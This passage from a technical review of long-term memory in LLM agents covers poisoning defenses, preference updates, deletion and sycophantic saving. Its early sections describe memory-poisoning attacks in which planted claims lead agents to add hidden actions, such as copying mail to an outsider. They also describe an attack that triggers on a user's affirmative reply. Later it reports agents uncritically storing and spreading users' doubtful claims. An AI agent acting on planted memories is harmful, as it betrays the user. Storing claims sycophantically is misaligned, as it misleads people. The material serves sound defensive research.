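Running each heartbeat in a fresh session prevents what the agent reads from entering the user's conversation. But like Codex's fresh runs, described earlier, the heartbeat then misses what the user said in the conversation unless someone saved it elsewhere. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Hermes offers both arrangements because a heartbeat inside the conversation suits a request to monitor something while the user and agent work on it. Other scheduled jobs start in isolation. To report a finding, an isolated run must still add text to the user's conversation, and that text can contain a false claim.

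Separate sessions also do little to protect memory files that every session can read. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenClaw agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete legitimate tasks, such as processing unread mail and updating memory, with one planted claim among the material. They then started a new session that received the memory files but none of the earlier conversation. The new session did what the attacker wanted in 50 of 60 trials when a user had started the first task, and in 47 of 60 when a heartbeat had. These rates are high partly because the agents were instructed to update their memory as part of the task, and the planted claims looked worth keeping.

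### Source labels and a check on promotion

Another defense is provenance, a record of whether a memory came from the user, the agent's own inference or outside content. But an agent may follow a routing rule even when it is labeled as coming from an unknown sender. In a preliminary test, Ma and colleagues put a harmless writing convention into an agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 office tasks although no user had asked for it. When the user's instructions overruled the convention, the agent never followed it.

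Their system, ZoneClaw, therefore restricts what the agent may do with each kind of memory. One zone holds the user's policy, which no agent can edit. A second holds trusted memory, and a third holds outside claims with their sources. The part of the agent that acts can't read the third zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against the policy and what is already trusted.

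Across four models, planted claims succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defense and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The last column covers only attacks that add a hidden action to the user's task, such as copying an email to an outsider, because the agent can still do the task correctly during these attacks.

| Version | Claim reached trusted memory | Attack succeeded | User's task done correctly |
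|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Sources recorded, but every claim copied into trusted memory | 59 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 20 of 30 |
| Gatekeeper without access to trusted memory | 46 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 29 of 30 |
| Full ZoneClaw | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 27 of 30 |

When the system recorded sources but did not control promotion, more than half of the attacks still succeeded, and the agent did worse at its ordinary work. With the full system, the agent completed three fewer of the 30 tasks. It also ran more slowly, because its parts had to wait for one another.

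The gatekeeper may also delay genuine updates, a drawback that is harder to measure. It admitted harmless new facts, such as a project's codename, in all 30 trials of a separate test. But a genuine notice that a documentation site has moved looks much like the false notice in these experiments, so a cautious gatekeeper may keep the agent on the old address until the user confirms the new one. The system's designers produced these results themselves, and they enforced the separation through each part's context and tool permissions, not through the operating system.

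### Leaving out threads that used outside content

Codex has a blunter setting, which according to OpenAI stops it from generating memories from threads that used outside context, such as web search or tools connected through MCP (a common standard for linking agents to other services). With the setting on, a false claim from a web page can't reach long-term memory through the thread where Codex read it.

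The setting also discards everything the user said there. If a programmer corrects Codex's use of `unwrap()` in a thread where Codex has also searched the web for an error message, the correction is lost with the search results. For people whose agents search in most sessions, the setting nearly turns memory off. TellOnce, the correction system described earlier, bases its rules on the user's own words, so it keeps the correction and ignores the web page. However, the agent also can't learn a useful rule from a document unless the user states it.

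### Asking before saving

Asking the user to confirm a save gives little protection unless the user sees the proposed entry and where it came from. In the heartbeat study, false claims entered long-term memory after the user had asked for a save.

An answer in the chat isn't a secure form of approval either. Dash and colleagues tried a set of attacks on OpenClaw, and the one stored most often (68% of the time) was designed to take effect when the user gave an ordinary affirmative reply. The approval should come through a separate control that outside text can't activate.

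Asking also interrupts people, and during an overnight run there is nobody to ask. The software can hold proposed memories until morning, but the agent must work without them until then, and a user who finds 40 waiting is likely to approve them without reading them. It would be more practical to ask only about entries that come from outside content and would change a recipient, a payment, a trusted source or a software version. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose stronger checks before an agent uses memories from background activity in sensitive tasks, but they didn't test these checks.

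## What happens when a user changes their mind?

A memory entry can come straight from the user, pass every check before storage and still be wrong a few months later. Suppose a manager tells an agent in March that she wants detailed weekly reports on a project, and the agent sends her two pages every Monday. In June she takes on three more projects and tells it to keep the reports to five lines.

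Four steps have to succeed for her to get a short report. The software has to detect that her remark changes a stored preference and then update the entry. Next Monday's run has to retrieve the new version, and the model has to act on it. If any step fails, she gets another two-page report and can't tell from it which step failed.

### Stated or implied, lasting or temporary

The manager explicitly stated a preference reversal, a change from one stored preference to an incompatible one. But people often mention only a new job or an injury, and the agent has to infer how their preferences have changed. Changes also differ in how long they last.

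| | Lasting | Temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "From now on, keep the reports to five lines." | "Include everything this week, because the auditors are coming." |
| Implied | A user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct answers | A user who cycles to work breaks a leg |

The chief executive example comes from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), and the cyclist example comes from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Both benchmarks cover changes that the agent has to infer.

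The five-line rule should replace the old preference, while the request for the auditors should apply once, without changing the stored preference. After the broken leg, the agent should stop suggesting the bicycle for now, but it has no reason to conclude that the user has given up cycling.

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often events change people's preferences. Participants named something new they planned to do and six preferences it might affect. They rated those preferences on a seven-point scale before the event and again two weeks later. Of 470 events, 17.5% moved between two and five of the six ratings by at least three points. The figure for an ordinary stored preference is probably lower, because participants chose preferences they thought might change and may have rated them inconsistently. An agent that rewrote its notes after every new job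 or trip would therefore usually be wrong.

### Waiting for an average to move

When nobody states a change, software can look for one in the user's behavior. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, score each turn of a conversation on response length, information density, formality, tone and emotional tone. For a numerical preference such as length, let *p*(*t*) be the score at turn *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method keeps two averages of these scores, blends them and compares them:

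- Sliding-window average: SW(*t*) = [*p*(*t* − *W* + 1) + … + *p*(*t*)] / *W*
- Exponential moving average: EMA(*t*) = β × EMA(*t* − 1) + (1 − β) × *p*(*t*)
- Blended estimate: *w*(*t*) = λ × SW(*t*) + (1 − λ) × EMA(*t*)
- Change signal: *C*(*t*) = |SW(*t*) − EMA(*t*)|

The window average weights the last *W* scores equally and leaves out older ones. The moving average keeps every score but reduces its weight a little with each new one. A larger β makes the moving average change more slowly, and λ sets the window average's weight in the blend. Sun and colleagues recommend a β between 0.8 and 0.95 and a λ between 0.4 and 0.7. When the change signal exceeds a chosen threshold, the software updates the prompt or memory and gives priority to the window. In the first version of the paper, Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025) also divided the signal by a measure of how much the two averages vary, so a noisy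 preference needed a larger gap between them.

The formulas work equally well with one score per session. Suppose the manager's preference for detail has long been 1 and flips to 0 in June. The table uses a window of five sessions and a β of 0.8, which gives new evidence a weight of 0.2.

| Sessions since the change | Window average | Moving average | Change signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
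| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If the agent switches to short reports once its estimate falls below 0.5, it switches after three sessions with the window and four with the moving average. With a β of 0.95, the moving average would take fourteen. The change signal is also slow here. It is still zero after the first session, because both averages fall by the same amount, and it never rises above 0.33, so a developer who set the threshold at 0.4 would miss a complete reversal.

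This slowness keeps the agent from overreacting. If the manager wants something different only once, both averages dip to 0.80 and the old preference survives. But the first session of a lasting change also produces 0.80, so at that point the agent can't use the averages to tell an exception from a reversal. It can use her wording, because she said "this week" for the exception and "from now on" for the reversal.

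A stated reversal should therefore take effect at once. The user has just told the agent directly what the averages can only estimate from indirect evidence, and if the agent waited for them to change, she would get three or four more long reports over most of a month. The software should also restart the averages from the new value. Otherwise the next calculation will still draw mostly on old scores and may switch her reports back to two pages.

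Even for unstated changes, the method is weak because it measures response length and information density from the agent's own answers. If the agent keeps writing two pages, the length score stays high whatever the manager wants. Scheduled work would make this worse if each unattended report counted as a session, because the agent's habit would then be treated as evidence of her preference. Sun and colleagues report better output when they added the method to existing memory systems, but they used LoCoMo, the recall test mentioned earlier, and scored answers by their overlap with reference answers. That doesn't show whether an agent notices a changed preference sooner.

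### Noticing a change nobody stated

Unlike a running average, a language model can draw on what an event usually implies. STALE tests this ability with 400 scenarios, each containing an old statement and a later one that implies the first is no longer true. In some scenarios both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In others, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg and the bicycle commute. Unrelated conversations surround the two statements, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

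Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The first was direct, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The second was based on the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was open-ended, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage correct for changes to the same fact, and the second is for knock-on effects.

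| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
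| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Models did far better when asked directly whether something had changed than when a request assumed it hadn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of the simpler changes when asked directly, but objected to only 30% of requests that relied on the same outdated facts. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues designed themselves, is the exception.

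Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable caution. In one example, a user says that dry heat drove a scorpion into their boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that they have moved away from Portland, but they could be traveling. The false-premise questions are also debatable, because a user who mentions riding every day may know that their leg has healed, and that request is the agent's newest evidence. Still, a sensible assistant would at least ask about the leg, and scores near zero mean that most systems don't mention the conflict.

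In HorizonBench, a model reads about six months of conversation with one of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens on average, and picks which of five replies suits the user now. When a life event has changed a preference, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

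Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than these scores. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Both differences were in the same direction for all 25 models, but they were small. The models also did badly on unchanged preferences, so most of the errors would have occurred even if nobody had changed their mind.

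In a smaller experiment that better isolates the problem of inference, Li and colleagues cut the history for 200 questions to only the relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Gemini. People could usually make the inference. After seeing the old preference and the event, most annotators picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of the 60 questions checked.

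Models handle clear statements much more easily, as long as those statements are in context. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) found that leading models answered every question correctly about simple updates of the form "X is now Y" when the whole history was in the context window. The manager therefore has a much better chance with a plain instruction than with a remark about her three new projects, though the agent's memory still has to preserve that instruction.

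### Updating the entry

Memory software often stores new information without updating the old. Chao and colleagues traced this in LightMem, the best existing memory system in their test. When the new statement arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. The rest stayed in memory, outdated, alongside the new ones.

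Memory systems make errors even when users state a change explicitly. In *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 simulated users talked with an assistant over about 52 sessions each. Some announced real changes, such as a new job or home. Some later contradicted a stable fact, such as their birthplace, and the benchmark counts the later statement as false. Others had conditional preferences, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six memory systems.

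| System | Changed facts | Contradicted facts | Preferences with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50 | 19 | 16 |
| Memobase | 41 | 42 | 24 |
| Letta | 40 | 22 | 84 |
| MemOS | 38 | 44 | 84 |
| A-Mem | 36 | 26 | 71 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 19 | 77 |

No system correctly answered more than half the questions about announced changes. The two that handled changes best, LangMem and Memobase, were also the worst at preferences with conditions. They may tend to treat each new statement as a replacement, so that a preference for milk in the evening overwrites one for coffee in the morning. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only six systems, which differ in many other ways.

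None of the benchmarks here, including MemConflict, tests one-off exceptions. The preferences with conditions come closest, because "this week" is also a condition. A system that loses "in the evening" would probably also lose the time limit on the manager's request for the auditors, and she would still get full reports long after the auditors had left.

The results for contradicted facts are harder to interpret. A real user who gives a different birthplace may be correcting an earlier mistake, and the software can't tell which statement is true without asking. An agent scores well here by keeping the first statement, which is the wrong behavior when the user is trying to correct it.

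When new evidence arrives, CUPMem, the system from the STALE experiments, explicitly decides whether to keep an old entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. It also checks entries that the change could affect indirectly, such as commuting habits after a move. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but on open requests the combination still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar check of dependent entries and keeps stale ones as historical records. The next section covers what happens to entries that an agent derived from the old preference.

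Agents that keep short notes can also lose the change. Patel tested models on 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed between sessions. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with all the relevant sessions in context, but only 77% when it had to read one session at a time and keep no more than 300 characters of notes. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91% to 64%.

The 300-character limit is severe, less than a quarter of what Hermes allows for its file about the user. To test whether lack of space was the problem, Patel ran GPT-4.1 mini on 25 questions. Accuracy dropped from 68% to 28% when the history increased from about two sessions to 48, and stayed at 28% when the notes could grow to about 7,150 characters. Twenty-five questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from longer notes.

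The published errors look more like ordinary forgetting than the failure to update that Patel describes. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Every question concerned a changed fact, so the test can't show whether agents lose changed facts more often than stable ones. Training for this task may help. In a single training run, Patel rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for answering with current values in synthetic histories, and its correct answers on the 78 real questions rose from 7 to 13.

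Patel also cites an OpenAI test of how well ChatGPT updates outdated context. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's success rate rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026, but the company hasn't released the test, so outsiders can't compare these results with the benchmarks above.

In scheduled work, the old preference may also be stored outside memory. If the saved prompt for the manager's Monday run asks for "a detailed report", the model will have two conflicting instructions even after her memory is updated correctly. The software would have to search her automations as well as her memories, or at least show her which automations still contain the old request.

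### Retrieving the new version

Once both versions are in the store, a search tends to favor the one that more closely resembles the request. A question about cycling to work, for example, resembles an old remark about cycling more than a recent one about a broken leg. For STALE's direct questions, LightMem ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence first 5.2%.

The search problem is worse when the change is only implied. On HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. Like the pollen note in the picnic example, a conversation about a promotion doesn't resemble the question it bears on. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with search results, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1%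 to between 40% and 42%. Accuracy was about the same, 42.8%, with the ten most recent turns, so preferring new material doesn't solve the problem.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) presents software that looks for remarks suggesting a change in the user's life, regardless of the question asked. It then searches earlier sessions for statements that each remark might replace. On a small development sample from STALE, the share of cases in which it found both the old and the new statement rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. Across all 400 scenarios, the share was 58.0%.

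When a user says a preference has changed, an agent can save the new preference with a link to the old one. Any search that finds the old entry will then also return the new one.

### Acting on it

An agent can retrieve the right memory and still give the wrong answer. In MemConflict, LangMem had the correct memory among its top three results for 78% of the questions about changed facts, but answered only 50% correctly. In STALE, LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the open requests, but 78.6% of its answers in those cases still failed. The earlier experiments with preferences that never changed showed the same gap between recalling a preference and applying it.

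Sun and He explain part of this gap with the example of a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin. The memory includes the move, but when the user asks for weekend ideas, the draft answer still relies on the user living in Seattle. It might assume cool weather or a short drive to the mountains, which both follow from the old fact, without mentioning the city.

This makes the error hard to catch by checking what the draft says. Sun and He had GPT-5.5 list the assumptions in draft answers and compare them with memory. The model identified the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all answers to false-premise questions, but in only 38% of answers to open requests. Giving it worked examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the rate for open requests to 13%.

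Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks the draft answer against each change. If the draft depends on an old value, another model call rewrites the answer. In the final version of the system, each proposed change must include quotations of both the old and the new statement stored in memory, and ordinary code confirms that the quotations exist and that the new one is later.

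On STALE, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% with the improved search alone. An earlier version of the audit raised this to 68.6%, and the final version raised it to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step that identifies changes, scored 69.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking the draft. Identifying specific changes added about four points, mainly on open requests.

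The audit also interferes when nothing has changed. The full version rewrote 80% of answers in a set of cases without conflict, mostly by adding a question for the user. A version that only repairs outdated answers rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so it is the better choice for most purposes. The audit brought no significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

### How much should an agent forget?

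Deleting the old entry looks like the simplest remedy, since an agent can't act on a preference it no longer has. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) shows why deletion helps and when it causes problems.

In an example from the paper, a user says on January 1, "I live in Boston," and on February 1, "I moved to Austin." When the model received both facts as plain sentences, it answered that the user lived in Boston. When the software removed the outdated fact and labeled the other as current, the model answered Austin. Deletion worked because the software had correctly identified the outdated fact.

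If the software had wrongly dropped Austin, the model would have seen only Boston and could not have recovered the right answer, however well it reasoned. If the software had wrongly kept both Austin and Boston in the prompt, the model might still have picked Austin.

Vinayaka tested whether removing outdated facts from a model's input improves its answers, using 530 synthetic questions, each with about ten stored facts already identified as current or outdated. One policy gave the model every fact without labels, and another removed those labeled as outdated. With perfect labels, removal raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 58.3% to 81.7% for a larger Claude Sonnet model. Adding headings and bullets without removing any facts made no clear difference.

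Vinayaka then corrupted the labels on a subset of 204 questions. As errors increased, dropping facts helped less and eventually lowered accuracy, by about 18 points for all three models at the highest error level. The break-even point was between 67% and 76% correct labels, depending on the model, though Vinayaka warns against using these figures as thresholds for real products.

In a further test with Haiku, wrongly dropping current facts was clearly more harmful than keeping outdated ones. The software made only one of these two types of error at a time. At an error rate of 20%, filtering still improved accuracy by 18.0 points when the software kept outdated facts, but by only 4.7 points when it dropped current ones. At 40%, the results were a gain of 10.7 points and a loss of 3.3 points, respectively.

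Soft retention is a compromise in which the software keeps every fact but labels the outdated ones and puts the current ones first. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were perfect and lowered it by 11.8 when they were least reliable. Wrong labels led the model to wrong answers even though every fact was still in the prompt.

| Approach | What the agent has after the move | Advantage | Main risk |
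|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | "Lives in Austin" | Short and unambiguous | A wrong update destroys the right fact |
| Appending with dates | "January 1: lives in Boston. February 1: moved to Austin." | Keeps the full history | The model has to work out which entry applies |
| Soft retention | "Current: Austin. Superseded: Boston." | Keeps the history and guides the model | A wrong label misleads the model |

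Vinayaka's experiment doesn't show how well dated entries work, because the plain sentences in the Boston example omit the dates. The experiment also concerns what goes in the prompt, which the software can choose again for each question, whereas overwriting changes the stored memory. An agent can keep both entries on disk and normally show the model only the current one. A mistaken label would then make some answers wrong, but the fact would still be stored.

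Vinayaka recommends that developers who have not tested their labels on realistic data give the model everything without labels. In one test, using results from a calibration set to choose between dropping facts and showing them all gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always dropping facts and 56.9% for always showing everything. The advantage over always dropping facts is small, and the evidence comes from one model and artificial errors. Vinayaka also tried to repeat the main effect on new questions from a published benchmark, but the result was inconclusive, with a gain of 3 points and an interval from −1 to 8.

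Keeping the history also matters because people change back. Some of Vinayaka's questions involve a user who states one value, switches to another and then returns to the first. In a small trial, Mem0 answered 4 of 17 such questions correctly. A simpler program that ordered facts by date also failed on these cases, because it treated the final statement as a duplicate of the first and ignored it. If the manager asks for detailed reports again in September, in the same words she used in March, software with that flaw will keep sending her five lines.

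## Does deleting a memory undo what the agent learned from it?

Suppose the manager opens her agent's memory in June and deletes the entry "Prefers detailed weekly reports". On Monday she still gets a two-page report. The agent had used that entry for three months, and each use may have left traces elsewhere.

Deleting a memory undoes what the agent learned from it only if the agent then behaves as though it had never stored that memory. The table lists what can prevent this.

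| What can survive | In the manager's case | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The original chat | Her request for detail in March | Deleting the chat, or stopping the agent from learning from it |
| Summaries | A recap of the March session that mentions long reports | Rewriting or deleting the recap |
| Derived memories | "Include the full budget table" | Checking every entry that depends on the old one |
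| Skills | A report-writing procedure with eight headings | Editing the procedure |
| Saved prompts | A Monday job that asks for "a detailed report" | Editing the job |
| Files | A dozen two-page reports in the project folder | Moving them, or telling the agent not to imitate them |
| Model weights | Perhaps a faint trace, if the developer trained on her chats | Nothing she can do herself |

Deleting a memory can leave behind derived memories, which are entries the agent inferred from it or wrote under its influence. These are hard to find because they needn't mention the original preference. For example, an agent that remembers a user's preference for detailed reports might save an instruction to include a budget table. That instruction would still make reports longer after the preference was deleted, but a search for "detailed" wouldn't find it. Old reports can also preserve the preference,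 because agents tend to copy past work. And if a background process rereads the chat where the agent learned the preference, it can infer it again, just as agents can repeat a mistake from the record of a past task.

Deleting the entry should also remove connected entries only if they have no other support. If the finance department also asked for the budget table, the agent should keep including it. The software therefore needs a record of everything each entry is based on.

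### Following a change through memory

*PACMI* presents a system that records these dependencies. It treats memory as a graph of entries, with arrows showing how they depend on each other. A "supports" arrow leads from an entry to a conclusion based on it, and a "used-by" arrow leads from a conclusion to a decision that relied on it. Researchers used the same idea in the 1970s to build truth maintenance systems, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed.

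In the manager's case, "Prefers detailed weekly reports" supports "Include the full budget table", and the agent used that conclusion to decide to reserve two hours for drafting every Monday. When she asks for five lines, PACMI adds her request to the graph and looks for entries it might affect. A language model labels the request's relation to each entry, for instance as an update, an added detail or no relation. Fixed rules then check the labels and let only a direct replacement or contradiction invalidate an entry.

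PACMI marks the old preference as superseded and follows the links from it to other entries. It gives each entry it reaches a new state but leaves the text unchanged. The state then raises or lowers the entry's score in later searches, depending on whether the question concerns the present or the past.

| State | Entry in the example | Score change, present | Score change, past |
|---|---|---|---|
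| Active | "Prefers detailed meeting notes" | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | "Include the full budget table" | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | "Reserve two hours for drafting" | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | "Prefers detailed weekly reports" | −0.22 | +0.12 |

The entry about meeting notes resembles the old preference but stays active because no arrow connects the two. Software that invalidated entries by similarity would probably have demoted it too. If several paths lead to one entry and would give it different states, PACMI uses the one lowest in the table.

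Before PACMI answers a question, it also uses a language model to compare the question with the superseded entries. If the question assumes that one of them is still true, PACMI adds a correction to the prompt.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, each with six memories and three questions: one about the present, one that assumed an outdated fact and one about the past. They compared PACMI with simpler methods, including plain rewriting, in which a language model edits old entries to match the new information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

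| Method | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| Plain rewriting | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| Linked notes (A-MEM style) | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

With plain rewriting, the system failed on 58 of the 100 questions about the past but answered every question about the present correctly. In one case, rewriting changed the user's home city from Berlin to Singapore, and the system could no longer say where the user had lived before. Overwriting an entry would work just as well if only its current value mattered, but in 68% of cases plain rewriting missed at least one other entry that was no longer current.

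PACMI's advantage over the linked notes came entirely from questions with an outdated assumption. Without the final check, its score on those questions fell from 97% to 50%. Following the arrows, the step that handles derived memories, made much less difference. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300 questions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The test was unlikely to show a large effect, because each case had only six old memories and the model usually saw the new information along with most of them. In a store with hundreds of entries, the model might see an outdated conclusion without its correction.

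The benchmark also specified which memory entries depended on which, so PACMI did not have to work out that the budget table depended on the preference for detail. PACMI's designers describe inferring such dependencies from raw text as an unsolved problem. Every dependent entry in the test was out of date, so the results don't show whether PACMI would wrongly demote a budget table that the finance department still wanted.

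### When a user's claim becomes a fact

A user has to recognize an entry to delete it, but agents often reword what they save. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that accept a doubtful claim from a user and save it to memory, which they call persistent sycophancy. In one example, a user insists that people should never throw things away to clear a cluttered room, and recommends keeping everything under a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as the user's preferred method. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the clients to catalog every item.

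The researchers built 1,600 tasks from 100 claims. They phrased each claim in four ways: as an opinion, as a note for the agent to remember, as a fact about the situation and as a procedure for future use. They also varied when the claim came up in the conversation. After five turns, the software erased the conversation but kept any notes the agent had written. The agent then answered three neutral questions in a new session. The researchers tested sixteen models in both Hermes and OpenClaw.

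A language model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, relied on it, treated it as fact or stretched it beyond its original scope. A run failed on a measure if any of its three answers did, and the failure rate is the average across the four measures. The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

Saving the claim probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because a model that readily accepts a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it when it has no notes. The gap was 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same model in the same framework. Those figures are fairer estimates of the effect of saving the claim, but they may still be too high because the researchers did not randomly assign which claims the agents saved.

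The agent often gave the claim more weight in its notes than the user had. In 38.8% of all runs, it recorded the claim as a lasting preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. In one task, the user described Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the US procedure for restructuring a company's debts, as a strategic reset. An OpenClaw agent stored this view in a profile of the user's business background and "philosophy", and its later answers received the worst score on all four measures. If the user later changed their mind about bankruptcy, they would have to find that opinion in a profile that looks like a biography.

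The later failure rate was 69.5% when the agent initially agreed to remember or apply the claim, compared with 21.6% when it challenged the claim. Agents that agreed saved the claim in 68.6% of runs. Phrasing also affected what agents saved. Hermes agents saved 23% of opinions but 74% of notes to remember, while OpenClaw agents saved 7% of opinions and 77% of procedures.

Many of these claims are preferences rather than false statements, and half come from personal disputes on an online forum, where the benchmark treats the top comment as the right answer. Saving a preference for Sentimental Archiving is reasonable if the user wants it for their own home, but applying it to clients who had never asked for it was an error. Saved claims also affected later questions on a different subject, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

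Newer models fail much less often. In Hermes, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. But across the latest models from four companies, the failure rate was still 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it had not.

### Taking a claim back

Mao and colleagues tried four remedies. The user could take the claim back in conversation, ask the agent to correct or delete the stored note, or tell it to treat every note as unverified. Each of these took two turns of conversation. The fourth remedy was a warning against saving the claim, in a weak and a strong version. The table gives failure rates. Where the researchers reported both, the rate for tasks whose later questions stayed on the same subject comes before the rate for all tasks.

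| Remedy | Same subject: Hermes / OpenClaw | All tasks: Hermes / OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% / 37.9% | 35.3% / 36.5% |
| Taking the claim back in conversation | 33.6% / 35.1% | – |
| Editing the stored note | 30.3% / 31.6% | 29.9% / 30.9% |
| Treating every note as unverified | 27.8% / 29.4% | – |
| Weak warning before saving | – | 33.6% / 34.3% |
| Strong instruction against saving | – | 29.3% / 29.9% |
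| Comparison: runs in which the agent saved nothing | – | 30.0% / 32.6% |

Editing the note worked better than retracting the claim in conversation, which fits the earlier finding that repairing the memory removed more of an error than repairing the chat. After two turns of editing, the failure rate was slightly lower than in runs where the agent had saved nothing. However, 75.2% of the saved claims were still in the notes in Hermes, and 76.5% in OpenClaw.

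Deletion can't explain most of this improvement. Without a remedy, the Hermes agents saved the claim in 22.8% of runs, and editing removed it from about a quarter of those, or fewer than 6 in every 100 runs overall. In OpenClaw, the overall rate fell by 5.6 points, but it would have fallen by only 3.9 even if every run with a saved claim had done as well as the runs without one.

The agents may have kept the claim but added that the user no longer held it. The test for whether a note contained the claim relied partly on shared words, so it could count such a note as a surviving claim. The request to edit may also have led agents to write a new note against the claim, which would help even if they had never saved the claim itself. The study didn't test either explanation, but both suggest that storing a correction can help more than having no note about the claim.

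Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, including when the later questions changed the subject. But it also makes the agent rely less on correct notes. The manager's agent would give her new five-line rule no more weight than the old one, and the study didn't measure how much useful personalization remained.

Telling agents not to save a claim worked about as well as editing afterward, but only with the strong instruction. That instruction cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2% in Hermes and from 23.6% to 13.9% in OpenClaw, so agents still saved many claims they had been told not to save. Prevention also requires someone to know in advance which claim is doubtful. The tests of all four remedies used one model, MiniMax-M3, and tasks based on only 100 claims, so differences of two or three points may not hold elsewhere.

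### What deletion does in ChatGPT

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. To remove something completely, the user has to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for other copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

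Some of the controls do less than a user might expect:

- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the information but doesn't delete its source.
- "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but keeps past chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may learn from those chats anew.
- Disconnecting an app prevents future access, but past conversations that used its content remain.

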